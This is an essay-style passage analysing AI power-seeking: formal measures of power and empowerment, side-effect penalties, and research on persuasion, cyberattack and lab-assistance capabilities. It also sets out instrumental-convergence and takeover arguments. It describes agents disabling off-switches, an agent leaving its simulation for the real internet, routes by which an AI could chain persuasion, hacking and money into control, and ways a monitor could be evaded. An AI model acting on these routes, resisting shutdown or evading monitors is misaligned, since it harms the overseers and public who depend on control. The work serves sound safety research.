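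Empowerment also depends on the agent's sensors. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, calculated the empowerment of each position in a simulated grid with a box in the middle. With one set of sensors, every position had the same empowerment, while with another, positions near the box had more. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit by including a term in the formula for which parts of the future the agent seeks to control. If the delivery robot could sense only whether it was switched on, the three places beyond the room would look the same to it, so the room would give it no empowerment.

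### Combining skill and position

Universal intelligence measures an agent's skill, which stays the same when the agent moves from one position to another, while POWER and empowerment measure the position. The room has a POWER of 3/4 whether the robot in it has excellent software or can't tell the exits apart, because the formula assumes the robot acts perfectly. Klyubin and colleagues say that empowerment also disregards how the agent actually behaves, and compare this to removing its controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. An agent in a state with high POWER may therefore lack the skill to use it, and the AI on the isolated disk has plenty of skill but is in no position to use it.

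Bits of optimization reflect both, as Hanson's objection about wealth showed, but they don't show how much each contributed. They also measure only one result against one set of preferences.

Turner and colleagues recognise the problem with assuming perfect play. It would be odd to say that a reader has the power to win the lottery just because some policy available to them picks the winning ticket. In an appendix, they define a second version of POWER, which replaces the best possible policy for each goal with the policy the agent would actually follow. If the robot picks a random exit whatever its goal, the room is worth 1/2 to it, no more than shutdown. If it identifies the best exit with probability *q* and otherwise picks at random, the room is worth 1/2 + *q*/4.

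A change in an agent's skill can also reverse which of two positions is better. In one example, an agent chooses between a left branch, where it can easily reach either of two permanent states, and a right branch, which has three. Reaching two of those three requires, for each, one exact action out of an astronomically large number, which the agent is very unlikely to find. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the right branch is worth 3/4 on average to an agent that plays perfectly, and the left branch 2/3. For an agent that knows everything except those two actions, the left branch is still worth 2/3 but the right is worth only 1/2.

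The same example shows how much POWER an agent can gain by learning while its position stays the same. At the start, when the agent acts at random, its POWER under the second version is 1/2. This rises to 3/4 once it can reach three of the five permanent states at will, and to 5/6 once it can reach all five.

This measure is close to the sense of power used in the argument about AI, because it depends on the agent, its position and a range of goals. It is also hard to apply to a real system, since that requires knowing what the system would do if it had each of a great many goals that it does not have.

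### Training agents to leave their power alone

These measures can also help limit the damage when designers give an agent a slightly wrong reward, as they often do. The designers can correct the reward later, but they may be unable to undo what the agent has already done. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) therefore penalise an agent whenever it changes how well it could pursue other goals. They reason that a broken vase hinders every goal that involves vases, and that the goal the designers should have specified may be one of them.

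Alongside the task reward *R*, they give the agent a set of auxiliary rewards *R*₁ to *R*ₙ. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most that the agent could collect of the auxiliary reward *R*ᵢ by taking action *a* in state *s* and playing perfectly for *R*ᵢ from then on. Writing ∅ for the action of doing nothing, the penalty is

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|,

summed over all the auxiliary rewards. The agent then maximises

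*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*).

Scale(*s*) is the sum of the values *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), and dividing by it keeps the size of the auxiliary rewards from affecting the result. The designer sets λ, and a higher λ makes the agent more cautious.

The vertical bars mean that the agent is penalized for gains in ability as well as losses. Penalizing gains discourages the agent from avoiding shutdown, although it also penalizes becoming better at the right goal, which designers don't object to. Suppose that staff are about to switch the agent off. If it does nothing, it will lose its ability to pursue almost every auxiliary goal. If it hides, it keeps that ability, which counts as a gain relative to doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also penalizes both gains and losses, on the ground that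 this helps to avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. The penalty also applies when an agent exchanges ability at one goal for an equal amount of ability at another, even though its average ability, and so its POWER, would stay the same.

The researchers tested the method in five small grid worlds, each with one side effect to avoid. In four of them, the agent could permanently push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, or stop a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, its task was to save a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, and the side effect was putting the vase back on the belt afterwards. The full method produced the best outcome in all five. An ordinary learning agent, trained only on the task reward, pushed the crate, bumped into the person and disabled the switch.

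They then changed one feature at a time to find out which mattered. When they penalized only losses, the agent disabled the off-switch, as expected from the argument about hiding. In another variant, they compared each situation with how things would have been if the agent had never acted. This agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have been smashed if the agent had done nothing. The full method avoids this by making a new comparison at each step between acting and doing nothing.

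Even so, the agent must look far enough ahead. A version that compared only the next step also disabled the switch, because an agent that does nothing now can still disable it a moment later, so disabling it now seems to make little difference. For an auxiliary goal of staying on, with the discount rate of 0.996 that the researchers used, the penalty is 1, whereas a comparison with being off would make it 250. When λ was too high (above 1), the agent never finished its task by reaching the target square, because doing so in these worlds ends the episode and with it every chance of auxiliary reward.

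The most interesting result for the theory of power is that five randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough for the agent to avoid side effects, though none was designed to describe a side effect. If the ability to achieve one goal had nothing to do with the ability to achieve another, the researchers would have expected to need an enormous number of rewards before one happened to resemble "avoid side effects". This is some evidence that abilities to achieve different goals rise and fall together, as they must if one number is to summarise them. But these were tiny worlds with a single hazard in each, where disabling a switch or jamming a crate affects nearly everything the agent could do afterwards.

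*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Its levels are random, side effects are common, and a small disturbance can spread for a long time. Learning many random goals there would have taken far too much data, so the researchers used a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network derived from random exploration of the game. Nobody had picked this reward for its relevance to side effects. The researchers then compared the resulting agent with one that sought only the game's own reward.

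### The empowerment of language-model agents

Grid worlds have states that a researcher can list. An AI agent that browses the web has a page of text in front of it, and two differently worded pages may describe the same situation. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, found a way to estimate empowerment from such text. Their quantity, effective empowerment, is the average of

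I(*a*; *s*\* | *s*),

the mutual information between the agent's action *a* in a situation *s* and a randomly chosen later situation *s*\*. There is no maximum in this formula. The researchers use the actions that the agent really tends to take, so they have in effect put the controller back into the shell, and the score depends on skill as well as position.

Researchers estimate an agent's influence by collecting records of the agent at work and converting the text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. They train neural networks to tell the situation that came later from situations taken at random from other records, once with the agent's action as a clue and once without it. The more the action helps, the more influence the agent had. In two simple games where the researchers could also calculate the correct values directly, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94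 with those values.

In these games, empowerment rose and fell with performance. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in a grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They also tested four models on simulated websites. In three of the four kinds of site, rank correlations between empowerment and reward ranged from 0.83 to 0.94. Across all the websites together, the correlation was only 0.39, though simpler measures, such as the number of different pages an agent visited, did worse. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the pattern may not hold for the much more capable agents of 2026.

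High empowerment did not always mean good performance. On the shopping site, higher empowerment did not go with higher reward, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices, not getting to the right page. On a copy of the discussion site Reddit, one model failed at its tasks but scored well on empowerment. In 40 per cent of its attempts, it had left the simulation for the real internet, where it could reach many more pages. In a customer-service test that every model nearly always failed, the smaller models scored higher on empowerment than the larger ones because they kept inventing invalid commands and received a different error message for each.

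Song and colleagues also tried to detect when an agent gains access to more of its surroundings. They changed a shop's administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could do anything else. OpenAI's GPT-4o, when it could remember its previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, against −0.09 for invalid ones. True mutual information is never negative, so the negative figure comes from estimation error. The agent received no reward for logging in, and the estimator was not programmed to treat passwords as important. The researchers suggest that a monitor could use such jumps to detect when an agent takes control of a system, without a list of every way it might do so.

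Such a monitor would miss some ways of gaining power. Song and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment does not capture an agent's indirect influence on what others believe and decide. An agent that persuaded an administrator to make the change might gain as much power as one that typed the password itself, without a comparable jump in its score.

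## How one source of power is turned into another

An agent that talks an administrator into revealing a password has turned influence over a person into access to a computer. If it then does paid work on that computer, it has turned access into money, which it could spend on renting more computers. The second step of the argument about AI is that such exchanges are generally possible. If they weren't, the source of an agent's power would matter a great deal, because a brilliant system with no money or allies couldn't use its intelligence to get them.

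Turning one source of power into another depends on an agent's surroundings as well as on the agent itself. This is why people who worry about powerful AI and people who think the worry is exaggerated disagree mainly about how much outside conditions would limit a capable system.

### Eight sources and what they could buy

An AI system could draw on at least eight sources of power.

| Source | What it could yield next | What the exchange depends on |
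|---|---|---|
| Quality of reasoning | Money from skilled work; access from finding flaws in software | Customers; flaws that nobody has fixed |
| Speed | More work per hour; more influence per conversation | Tasks that don't involve waiting |
| Number of copies | Many parts of a job done at once | Jobs that divide into parts |
| Computing power | Speed, copies, longer reasoning | Permission, or some other way, to run on the machines |
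| Money | Computing power, staff, advice | Sellers, and someone to hold the account |
| Access to systems | Information, money, computing power | Owners who don't notice or can't respond |
| Influence over people | Money, access, authority | Listeners who have something to give |
| Legal authority | Control of budgets and staff | An institution that grants it and keeps granting it |

People can't do much to speed up their thinking or copy themselves. In chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes a mind that does what a human mind does but much faster, so that the outside world seems very slow to it. He also describes a collective of many smaller minds. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the chapter, explains that such a collective is especially good at tasks that can be split up and done in parallel, and that adding more minds improves it.

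Neither thinking faster nor running more copies helps much with a task that consists mostly of waiting. Suppose a plant breeder needs a 40-hour working week to plan an experiment and then four weeks for the seedlings to grow. A system that thinks a hundred times as fast finishes the planning in 24 minutes, but this only shortens the project from five weeks to about four. A hundred copies of the system could plan a hundred experiments, but the seedlings in each would still need four weeks to grow.

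An AI system generally can't own property or sign a contract in its own name, so it needs a person or company to hold money and use legal authority on its behalf. That may be its owner, someone it has persuaded, or someone it has deceived.

An exchange can also work and still leave the agent worse off. Suppose a system uses €100 of computing power a day to produce translations. If the translations sell for €120, the system can buy more computing power than it used and do more work the next day. If they sell for €90, it has still turned computing power into money, but it will have less of both each day. To show that an agent strong in one source of power could build up the others, we therefore have to show both that each exchange is possible and that the agent gets enough back.

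### Bostrom's strategic capabilities

In chapter 6, Bostrom asks which abilities would matter most to an AI that wanted to take control of the world. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 8*, her reading-group guide to the chapter, lists six:

- *intelligence amplification*, for improving its own intelligence
- *strategizing*, for achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition
- *social manipulation*, for gaining support and escaping human control
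- *hacking*, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure
- *technology research*, for creating weapons, surveillance or space transport
- *economic productivity*, for earning money.

Most of these capabilities turn skill into something else. Hacking, for example, turns it into hardware and money, and technology research turns it into military force. Bostrom doesn't assume that an AI would start with all six. A system very good at AI research but hopeless with people might use its research skills to build itself better social skills. A participant in the reading group's discussion suggested routes in the other direction. A system with a talent for manipulation could get human AI researchers to improve it. A system with only roughly human social skills could do the same with enough money, which it might get through business or hacking.

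Bostrom calls one of these capabilities a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. A system that could beat any human hacker would not meet this standard if the world's security teams, using their own software, could together keep it out. If a system did meet the standard, it is hard to see who could refuse it an exchange. The difficult question is whether a system could get that far by exchanging smaller advantages while people could still refuse.

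How one source of power is turned into another depends partly on what intelligence is. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom uses three quite different conceptions of it, including the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can perform and a measurable quantity on a single dimension. If intelligence is a single quantity, a system that increases it to do better research should also become a better negotiator. If it is a collection of abilities, the system may need separate training in negotiation, perhaps including a lot of practice with real people.

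### Who decides how much power a system gets

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this focus on intelligence is a mistake. In passages quoted in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a critical reply from AI Futures Project, they say that intelligence is poorly defined and that the property at stake is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They recommend asking how technology has affected humanity's power.

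In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the blogger dkalish explains the disagreement using a diagram from the essay. People who fear superintelligence assume that a more capable system will inevitably be more powerful, so they concentrate on keeping control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions, incentives and regulations affect whether capability leads to power, and that safety depends on getting these right.

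An accountancy firm, for example, may hire a brilliant graduate and still not let her sign cheques. Her ability turns into authority only when the partners decide to grant it, perhaps after watching her work for years, and they can later reverse that decision.

As evidence that institutions are this cautious, Narayanan and Kapoor cite about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their future, such as whether they will commit another crime. Most of these systems rely on statistical techniques that are decades old, and safety is a major reason. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate when its developer tested it, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In slides that share the essay's title, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products built on it, their early adoption, and the later adaptation of users and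 organisations, and he sees a big gap between models and products.

The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very fast progress, replies that the most eager adopters will set the pace. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis tool, but in a study the group cites, 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions formally deciding to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor give figures that suggest slower adoption. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The AI Futures Project thinks hours are a poor measure, since an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting.

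The doctors show that a system can influence important decisions without an institution's approval. But influence on a decision isn't the same as power. If a chatbot happens to give bad advice on tariffs and an official follows it, the chatbot has had a large effect without pursuing any goal, like Russell's walker with the cigarette. It would gain power only if it could use such occasions to achieve a goal.

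### Experiments, chance and other people's consent

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that some knowledge is slow to acquire, however clever the learner is. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because errors on real roads can cause serious harm and developers could expand their tests only gradually. Drug development and economic policy may require experiments on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies would, or should, let AI developers scale up those experiments quickly.

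The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It concludes that self-driving cars were slow to improve because they learned too little from each hour on the road, and sees no reason why AI systems should always be worse at this than people. This answer works well for driving but less well for medicine. A trial to find out whether a drug prevents relapse for five years has to last five years, however much researchers learn from each patient. Better reasoning could still reduce the number of trials by helping them choose which drugs to try.

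Chance sets another limit. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can far outperform people at chess, but think such large advantages are confined to simple games with few sources of error. In many real systems, more skill improves forecasts surprisingly little. Suppose that small errors in a forecast double every two days, as they might in a model of the weather. A forecaster who measures the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely gains only about 20 more days of useful forecasts, because a thousand is about ten doublings. To get another 20, she would have to make her measurements another thousand times more precise.

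Ernest Davis, a computer scientist quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, questions whether more intelligence brings much more power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power compared with other animals. Davis replies that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. Bostrom also compares a supercomputer's relation to a human with a human's relation to a mouse. Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse, since elephants have far larger brains than mice but don't govern them.

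A comment in Grace's reading group suggests a possible reason for this pattern, which is that humans may owe their success less to general intelligence than to their ability to store knowledge and pass it on. Another participant added that people 20,000 years ago were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to people with modern technology, though someone else replied that early humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. If this explanation is right, it weakens the case for treating intelligence as the source of power. It isn't very reassuring about AI, though, because computers are already good at storing and passing on information, and developers can copy what one system has learned to any number of others.

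The group also discussed an AI that becomes so good at trading shares that it acquires a large part of the world's wealth. One participant thought that governments would close the stock markets before letting a single trader become so dominant. This may be too confident, but an agent that relies on money or legal authority can lose that power when others begin to fear how it will use it. If the markets closed, the AI would still be skilled at trading but could not use that skill.

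### Turning speed into influence, and influence into money

Some of the best evidence that AI systems can make these exchanges comes from research on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments, with nearly 19,000 conversations in total, that compared AI systems with human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes.

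The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI systems shifted it 4.6 points more than the human persuaders did.

The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost immediately, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To test whether this explained the AI's advantage, the researchers made an AI write short messages at the debaters' pace, and its lead disappeared. It then matched debaters who had spent about eight hours studying and practising against the AI that had beaten them. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, while the slowed-down AI made about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted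 the change in opinion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. So the AI seems to have won by turning speed into influence, and the experiment gives little reason to think it reasoned better than the debaters.

The fourth experiment tested whether influence could yield money. Participants talked either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. But the sums were small and went to a well-known charity. Persuading someone to send their savings to a stranger, or to reveal a password, would be much harder.

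Most of the influence also faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. An agent that wanted to use this kind of influence would therefore have to act quickly or keep talking to the same people.

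It is also unclear whose power such a system would increase. Hackenburg and colleagues think influence could go to the organisations that can afford the best systems, or to the companies that build them and decide which positions the systems argue for. In either case, people would gain most of the power from the AI's persuasive ability, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

### Turning skill and computing power into access

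The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether AI systems can gain control of computer networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes an April 2026 test in which researchers directed Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic, to attack a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps, and AISI estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

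Performance kept improving as the researchers let the model process more text, up to the limit of their budget. This is direct evidence that computing power can provide access, because an operator who pays for more computing power gets further into the network with the same model.

Progress since then has been quick. Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes a May post in which AISI said that a newer version had completed the simulation in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which the April version had never done, in three of ten attempts. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in February that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and the latest models had substantially exceeded that rate. It was unclear whether this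 was a new trend or a single jump.

But the simulated company was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI concluded in April that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The test ended at the takeover, so it did not measure whether an AI could keep control after the owners noticed, or turn that control into money. It also did not show whether a model would attempt such an attack without being told to, which depends on the model's goals.

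### Turning an AI's knowledge into someone else's skill

An AI system without a body can act in the physical world by advising people. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how well this works in a laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of biological tasks with minimal guidance. Half could use the internet but not AI models, while the rest could also use leading models from three companies.

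The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. A later analysis of the pooled results from all the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

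AI did seem to help people get started. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers monitored. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of that group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the group without AI, although this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In another task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups said that YouTube had helped them most.

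Some of these difficulties may not last. The models dated from mid-2025, and a better one would make fewer mistakes about materials. It still could not steady a beginner's hand or notice anything the beginner failed to describe. The trial tested only whether the models could make a novice more capable. A system that could hire an experienced technician would not have to rely on novices, but the experiment did not test how easily a system could do that.

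### Turning code into software that people use

AI systems are much better at programming than at advising beginners in a laboratory, but even in programming the final gains are smaller than the early ones. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The study was not randomised, so something else may have changed when developers adopted the tools, though the researchers found no difference in trends before adoption.

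With all three generations of AI tools, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits (recorded sets of changes) rose by 180 per cent, but the number of projects they worked on rose by only 50 per cent, and finished releases by 30 per cent. In four large app marketplaces, new apps had generally become more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or users needed more time to find them.

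Demirer and colleagues think that people became the bottleneck, since someone still has to review the code and decide what to release. They describe how far AI output can replace human effort by an elasticity of substitution, which is zero if neither can replace the other at all and grows as replacement becomes easier. Their estimate is 0.25, which is low. To see what this means, consider a single stage of production in which AI supplies an amount *A*, people supply an amount *H*, and the two have equal weight. Output is then

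(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If the AI's contribution (*A*) and people's contribution (*H*) are both 1, output is 1. Doubling *A* raises output by 21 per cent, and multiplying *A* by ten raises it by 26 per cent. Even unlimited AI work would not raise output by more than 26 per cent if people did no more than before.

Whether this limit would hold for a more capable system depends on why people review the code. If they do it because AI makes too many mistakes, better models could take over the reviewing, and the bottleneck would move or disappear. But better models might make no difference if a company wants a person to be responsible for what it sells. The figures don't distinguish between these reasons, and they leave out software that companies make for their own use. It is also unclear whether similar bottlenecks would slow AI systems that were improving AI.

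### Exchanges without a test

None of these four studies tests whether an AI could gain legal authority. The AI Futures Project expects that companies with superintelligent systems could use them to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape, and the persuasion experiments make this somewhat more plausible. But participants in those experiments heard from one persuader and no one on the other side, and they had little to lose by changing their minds. An official usually has time to consult colleagues, hears from people who object, and may have to defend the decision in court.

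The studies also test exchanges separately, whereas an agent building up its power would have to make several in a row. If it needs four exchanges and has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding at each, its chance of completing the series is about 24 per cent. With two independent ways of making each exchange, its chance rises to 91 per cent at each step and about 69 per cent for the series. A critic who looks at one planned route may therefore think it very unlikely to work, while someone who considers the many routes open to a fast system with many copies may think that one of them probably will. But the routes may not be independent. If an administrator realises that an AI has tried to trick her into revealing a password, she may disconnect the machine it was going to hack next.

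## Why agents with different goals would have reason to seek power

The third step of the argument about AI is that an agent will usually have a better chance of getting what it wants, whatever that is, if it has more power. It may therefore seek power even if its designers never gave it a desire for power itself. For example, a system that could turn its skill into money, and the money into more computers, may have reason to do so because the computers would help it achieve its other goals.

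In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and said they would be present unless someone explicitly counteracted them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone who tries to do that. It also has a reason to break into other people's machines and copy itself onto them. Omohundro compared it to a human sociopath obsessed with chess. The robot could do all this without disliking anyone, because its goal doesn't include other people's interests.

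Designers could try to counteract a drive, for example by denying a robot access to its own code. Omohundro expected a capable system to try to get around such restrictions, perhaps by building a second system to do the calculations it could not do itself. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he wrote that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood why a chess robot would protect itself, but that very smart people still argued strongly against the idea.

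Bostrom prefers not to use the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the agent feels and might resist. People usually fill out their tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with most of the things they want, not because they have a drive to do it.

### Five instrumental values and one theorem

Bostrom lists five things that a wide range of agents would have reason to pursue: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping the same final goals), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. To see how each could help, suppose a research institute asks an AI system to prove a theorem within a year. A proof exists, and the system has a 10 per cent chance of finding it in each month of searching. Its chance of success over twelve months is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent.

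| Instrumental value | What happens | Chance of a proof by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| None | The system searches for twelve months | 72% |
| Self-preservation | It fails to prevent the institute from switching it off after three months | 27% |
| Goal-content integrity | It fails to prevent the institute from retraining it after three months to want to write crosswords | 27% |
| Cognitive enhancement | It learns a new branch of mathematics, which doubles its monthly chance | 93% |
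| Technological perfection | It writes faster software, which does two months' searching in one | 92% |
| Resource acquisition | It gets a second computer, which searches independently | 92% |

The system would have the same reasons if the institute had asked it to design a bridge, although the figures would differ. This is why Bostrom thinks we may be able to predict some of what a very intelligent agent will do while knowing almost nothing about its final goals. He doesn't think we could predict its methods, since it may find ones that would not occur to us.

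Four of the five values are easy to understand as forms of power. Cognitive enhancement improves the system's skill, a second computer improves its position, faster software lets it do more with the computer it has, and self-preservation keeps the power it already has. Goal-content integrity is less obviously a form of power, because the retrained system can do just as much as before. But a system that now wants a proof would lose the power to get it if its abilities went to writing crosswords, just as a minister who loses her post loses power even though the ministry can do as much as ever.

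### When the reasons fail

Bostrom says that these values help in a wide range of situations, but not all. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. He mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. Software that can copy itself may have no reason to preserve a particular copy, as long as some copy goes on pursuing the same goal. An agent may even have a reason to change its final goals. If nobody trusts it enough to make a deal, it could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others verify the change.

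Other philosophers have objected to individual items on the list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Once the system wants to write crosswords, leaving the theorem unproved doesn't frustrate any goal it has. But Bostrom's argument concerns the system before the change, when it still wants the proof and can foresee that retraining would make one less likely. Bales and colleagues report Peter Salib's objection that an AI may be unable to control the goals of its improved successor, and so might regard improving itself as a risk to avoid. If so, the safest way for the system to get more computing done may be to acquire a second computer and leave its own design unchanged.

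Bostrom accepts that trying to acquire resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to do so, or whose rivals are as powerful as it is. He thinks an agent would have a much stronger reason to seek power if it had fairly unbounded goals and could become the first superintelligence, because it might then be able to shape the whole future as it preferred.

### Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe

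An agent can have a reason to seek power without this leading to disaster. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out what else would have to be true in the six premises about the years up to 2070 listed at the start. His argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and that model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining power over people. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, makes plans but lacks the third property. Its model covers only the board, so it could not represent the fact that a larger computer would help it win.

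Each premise assumes the earlier ones are true. The fourth is that some of these systems, once in use, will seek power in unintended ways that together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that this power-seeking will grow until it has permanently disempowered roughly all of humanity. Carlsmith puts less emphasis than many earlier writers on extremely fast progress or on one system coming to dominate the world, and tries not to assume that AI systems maximise a utility function.

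He concentrates on power-seeking because it makes a mistake harder to correct. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or to stop anyone from cleaning it up. A system that wanted to keep its power would work against the people trying to take it away. One that caused harm without seeking power would not resist being stopped, and it could do only as much damage as its existing power allowed.

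Carlsmith calls power useful "almost by definition", which fits his use of the word to mean, roughly, whatever helps many different agents achieve many different objectives. But this definition doesn't settle whether control over people counts as power, or whether the systems people actually build will pursue it.

AI systems might not plan or pursue goals in the way this argument assumes. Carlsmith notes that many valuable tasks, such as translation, don't seem to require planning or an understanding of power. Bales and colleagues cite Eric Drexler's argument that building advanced AI systems without goals in the relevant sense is both possible and desirable. But Carlsmith also argues that many tasks do benefit from planning, and that training a planner may be the most efficient way to get a system that does them well, even where other designs are possible.

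In April 2021 Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised this to more than 10 per cent. He describes the original estimate as subjective and highly unstable. Slightly higher probabilities for the premises can double it. He gave the first premise a probability of about 65 per cent. The figures for the other five here are illustrative, not his own. If each has a probability of 60 per cent, the product of all six is about 5 per cent. If each has a probability of 70 per cent, it is about 11 per cent.

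### Wanting money without robbing a bank

Thorstad distinguishes three claims, and thinks that arguments like Carlsmith's need the last and strongest:

- *Goal Realization*: certain things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

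In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom infers Goal Pursuit, a claim about what agents will do, from Goal Realization, a claim about what would help them achieve a goal. Thorstad objects to this inference because an agent usually has more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

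Goal Pursuit can be true without Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Most people seek some money and influence, but far fewer seek great power when it would seriously harm others, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most of them find ruling the world unappealing. So an argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit must show that AI systems would not only find power useful and sometimes seek it, but also care so little about the consequences for people that they would accept disempowering humanity to get it.

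Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he has other values that outweigh the money. The theorem-proving system may have no such values, so the example does not show that an AI system would hold back as he does. If the second computer is running a hospital's appointment system, taking it over still raises the chance of a proof from 72 to 92 per cent, and a system whose only goal is the proof has no reason to weigh the cancelled appointments against this gain. The orthogonality thesis implies that a system could be very intelligent and still lack any concern for the patients. Its designers therefore have to make sure that its concern for people outweighs whatever it could gain from power, which is a large part of what AI researchers mean by alignment.

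An AI system that cares a little about people may still disempower them. Suppose a system assigns a value of −1,000 to disempowering humanity and a value of 1 to each theorem it proves. It will leave people alone if taking control would let it prove 500 more theorems, but it will take control if it could prove 2,000 more. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment "rapid swamping", because an achievable amount of something else outweighs the harm to people. He uses "catastrophic underweighting" for cases where the system gives the harm itself much too little weight. Misalignment can also be far milder, and nobody would need to worry about a system that valued green tea slightly too highly.

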